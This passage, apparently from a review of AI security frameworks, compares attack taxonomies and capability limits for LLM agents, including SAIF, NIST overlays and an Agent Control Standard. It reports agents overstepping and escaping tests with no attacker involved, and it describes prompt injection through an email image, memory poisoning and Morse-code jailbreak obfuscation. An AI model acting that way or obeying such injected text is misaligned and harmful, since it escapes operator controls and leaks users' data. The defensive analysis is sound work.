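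Both approaches lead to the same defence against resource exhaustion, since a budget is a capability limit that also appears on attack lists. Maiorano's budget controls stopped every attack in this category, but the applications were simulated. An attacker cannot exceed a budget that software enforces, but can still waste money within it. If the cap is five times the cost of a normal answer, decoy puzzles can make every answer cost almost five times as much.

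A false answer can lead either the agent or its owner to take a wrong action. A capability limit can require an agent to take every account number from a trusted record, but it can't stop the owner of the example assistant from reading a false number on the screen and typing it into a banking website.

When a model oversteps without an attacker, the advice depends on which list the reader uses. OWASP's excessive agency category fits this case better than anything in ATLAS. The evidence that isolation works is Anthropic's judgement about escapes in its own tests, not an experiment, and isolation can't be used when a test needs internet access.

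An instruction saved in memory gets around any limit that applies to one session at a time, unless it keeps its "untrusted" label. Even with the label, a note such as "Hartmann's prices are usually the lowest" changes the advice the owner gets without requiring the assistant to do anything forbidden.

### One direct comparison

Zhang and colleagues' refund tests used the same attacks on a filter and CaMeL, so the two defences can be roughly compared. CaMeL stopped 53 more attacks than the filter per 1,000 attacked tasks, but left 847 more tasks unfinished per 1,000 ordinary tasks. If attackers interfere with one task in a hundred, CaMeL is the better choice only when a successful attack causes a loss at least about 1,600 times the value of a completed task (99 × 847 ÷ 53 ≈ 1,582). A loss that large seems unlikely for ordinary refunds but plausible for an agent that can transfer a company's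 savings.

This calculation depends heavily on the strict policies the testers wrote for CaMeL. An attacker who adapted to the filter would probably shift the calculation in CaMeL's favour.

### What attack lists do that capability limits do not

When software blocks an image from loading, its log records the blocked request but not whether a thief, a careless newsletter designer or the model itself caused it. Somebody has to investigate, name what happened and tell others.

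Shared names make it possible to connect reports of related attacks. CoSAI's *Coalition for Secure AI Risk Map* points out that people have called the same trick prompt injection, instruction hijacking, prompt hacking and jailbreaking. If two companies report one criminal's attacks under different names, people may not notice the connection.

The test escapes now have a name too. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant actions that neither the operator nor an adversary directed, and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September 2026 executive order told US agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence".) The document's ten voluntary practices include notifying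 the government and sharing information publicly.

Under this definition, responders can use the name only once they know that no attacker was involved, which they may not know on the first day. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) uses a broader category that covers attacks on these systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. Responders can apply that label before they find the cause.

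Attack lists also help with detection and testing. Monitoring teams need to know the signs of an attack even when a limit stops it, because repeated attempts are a warning. Testers need ideas for getting past the limits. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) lists 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. A team worried about "communication compromise" can look up that objective and test for impersonated users, changed tool calls and messages altered between agents. Each technique appears under one objective, but Chang and colleagues warn that a technique often supports several objectives or is one step in a longer attack.

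Auditors can compare two companies more easily if both report against the same numbered list of attacks. Each agent's permissions are different, and an auditor who reads them still needs some idea of what they should prevent. Examples of attacks also help with teaching, because a student who has never seen a leak like the one in the logo email will find it hard to understand why an email assistant shouldn't load pictures.

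### The Secure AI risk map

Some newer designs keep the attack names but no longer match each attack with one defence. Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) starts from the parts of a system, and its *SAIF Risk Map* shows where each of 15 risks enters, where people can notice it and where they can reduce it. Denial of service, for instance, can arise from too many requests to the application or from the way the model works, but the map places the remedies in the application.

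Google's *Controls* describes 24 controls. Sixteen are linked to particular risks, with 40 links in total, and 14 of those 16 controls address two or more risks. Most of the other eight, such as red teaming, apply to every risk. Six risks have only one specific control, but each of those controls also addresses other risks, so no control and risk are matched one to one.

The logo email involves three of the risks: prompt injection, sensitive data disclosure and "rogue actions", meaning unintended actions that a model's output triggers. Only one specific control, checking a model's output before other software uses it, is linked to all three, and it could stop the image request. Looking for a control shared by several risks can therefore lead to a good answer. Someone who looks up only prompt injection will also find that control, along with input filters and training, but not limits on the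 agent's permissions, which Google links to the other two risks and not to prompt injection, much as MITRE does in ATLAS.

In September 2025 Google gave the data behind the map to the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards consortium OASIS Open, according to CoSAI's *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (2025). CoSAI maintains the data as a public set of files and has added seven roles, such as model provider and application developer, that identify who owns each control and whom each risk affects. The roles should help with boundary cases like the price list, because a team can ask who owns the relevant controls without first agreeing on a category.

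In October 2025 CoSAI split the single box for agents and plugins on its map into parts including tools, memory and retrieved documents. It has not yet drawn supply-chain risks explicitly, because they can affect almost every stage. Each link still joins one control to one risk, so the map can show which controls several risks share, but not the order of an attacker's steps.

### NIST's control overlays

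NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of controls that many organisations already use for ordinary computer systems. An overlay adapts a selection of these controls to one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes five use cases: generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, teams of agents, and the work of AI developers. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes the agents in a team as coordinating their actions. Treating teams as a separate use case makes sense because agents that are safe alone can be unsafe together.

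NIST's (2026) outline for predictive AI lists each control with the stage of a model's life it applies to, any changes needed for AI, and the ID numbers of the relevant attacks in NIST's taxonomy. The 11 worked examples contain 21 links to attacks, including two for least privilege and five for a control that stops data from leaving. Six controls have only one link each, but in every case another control addresses the same attack.

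The use case determines which controls apply, but the attack list still affects the selection because NIST starts by mapping its attack taxonomy to the catalogue. That taxonomy has no entry for a model that oversteps with no attacker involved, though the overlays might still cover this case. They assume an organisation has already adopted the catalogue's standard set of controls for moderate-impact systems, which includes least privilege, and the outline explicitly extends least privilege to AI agents.

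The overlays are behind schedule. NIST first aimed to publish a draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, then by the quarter that ended in June 2026. On 20 October, when NIST renamed the project to match the executive order, the project's page listed nothing newer than the January outline. NIST plans to publish the volume on agents last and to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. For now, the developer of the example assistant can use the general catalogue but has no finished overlay for agents.

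### The Agent Control Standard

The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Agent Control Standard* starts from what an agent does. It defines hooks, which are points where the agent's software lets an outside policy intervene. A May 2026 draft of version 0.1.0 has 16 hooks, including a tool call, a tool's result, the storing of a memory and the agent's answer. At each hook, a separate "guardian" can reply with allow, deny, modify, ask or defer.

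The standard leaves the policies to whoever deploys the agent, so any link between a threat and a control comes from those policies. One hook can enforce rules against several threats, and an attack may pass several hooks. The logo email would reach the guardian when the mail tool returns it, during the file search, and again in the answer, where the guardian could remove the image. The draft also requires a running record of the session, so a policy could take earlier steps into account, for example by forbidding outside images once the assistant has opened a private file.

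Some useful parts of the standard are optional. The guardian needs the "provenance" profile, which records the origin of each piece of data, to detect that a stranger supplied the image address. The draft says that designs like CaMeL and FIDES depend on this profile, but an agent can comply with the standard without it. The hook for storing memories is only recommended, so a minimal version might not pass to the guardian the instruction that an attacker leaves for later.

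The security company Zenity announced the launch of the Agent Control Standard in May 2026, and the OWASP GenAI Security Project announced its donation on 2 September. The standard is still at an early stage. A roadmap in a copy of the project's files, also titled *Agent Control Standard*, calls version 0.1 a public preview. It schedules a sample guardian for version 1 and, for version 3, an agent that supports denying and modifying actions. Microsoft has a separate Agent Control Specification with the same initials.

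### Several labels for one attack

In *SoK*, an October 2025 systematisation of prompt security since extended to 272 studies, Hong, Wu and colleagues instead use separate sets of labels for how an attack works, how a defence works, and which weakness in the model the attack exploits. A method gets every label that fits.

Suppose a user splits a forbidden request into harmless parts and writes each part in Morse code. The attack gets one label for decomposition and another for obfuscation, so a defender can see that a filter that reads Morse code addresses only the obfuscation. Another 2026 survey assigns overlapping methods by their dominant mechanism, which would leave this attack with only one of the two labels. The labels for weaknesses also give defenders a reason to look for one fix that works against several attacks.

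Hong and colleagues then tested 20 attacks and nine defences on 11 models, with three automated judges. Leaving out a single method could reverse one class of attack's advantage over another, so testing two or three examples from a class is weak evidence that a defence covers it. Some defences caused a model to give a harmful answer where it had previously given a safe one. In other cases, the attack success rate was low only because the model couldn't carry out the disguised request.

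They therefore tie each result to a particular combination of model, attack, defence, test sample and judge. Such results are more trustworthy than a one-to-one match between an attack and a control, but much harder to use in a security plan. The tests also cover only single-message jailbreaks, one of the eight threats in the table. The test platform, data and leaderboard are public.

### Comparing security outcomes

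Published comparisons of frameworks can measure coverage without measuring security. Chang and colleagues rate their own framework alongside ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy, OWASP and industry guidance on seven topics, such as supply chains and the use of several agents. Their framework gets a "yes" on all seven, and none of the others gets more than one. A "yes" means only that a framework includes the topic, and doesn't show that companies following the framework lose less data.

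Tests like the one by Zhang and colleagues measure the security of defences that researchers chose and installed. A team that reads OWASP's guide might choose the same filter, a worse one, or a limit on permissions. To compare the frameworks themselves, researchers could give many teams the same unfinished email assistant and randomly assign each team either OWASP's guide or a set of capability rules. The same adaptive attackers would test every finished assistant, and the researchers would count leaks, wrong payments and unfinished tasks. Some trials would have no attacker, such as one in which the assistant handles an email with a date that is easy to misread.
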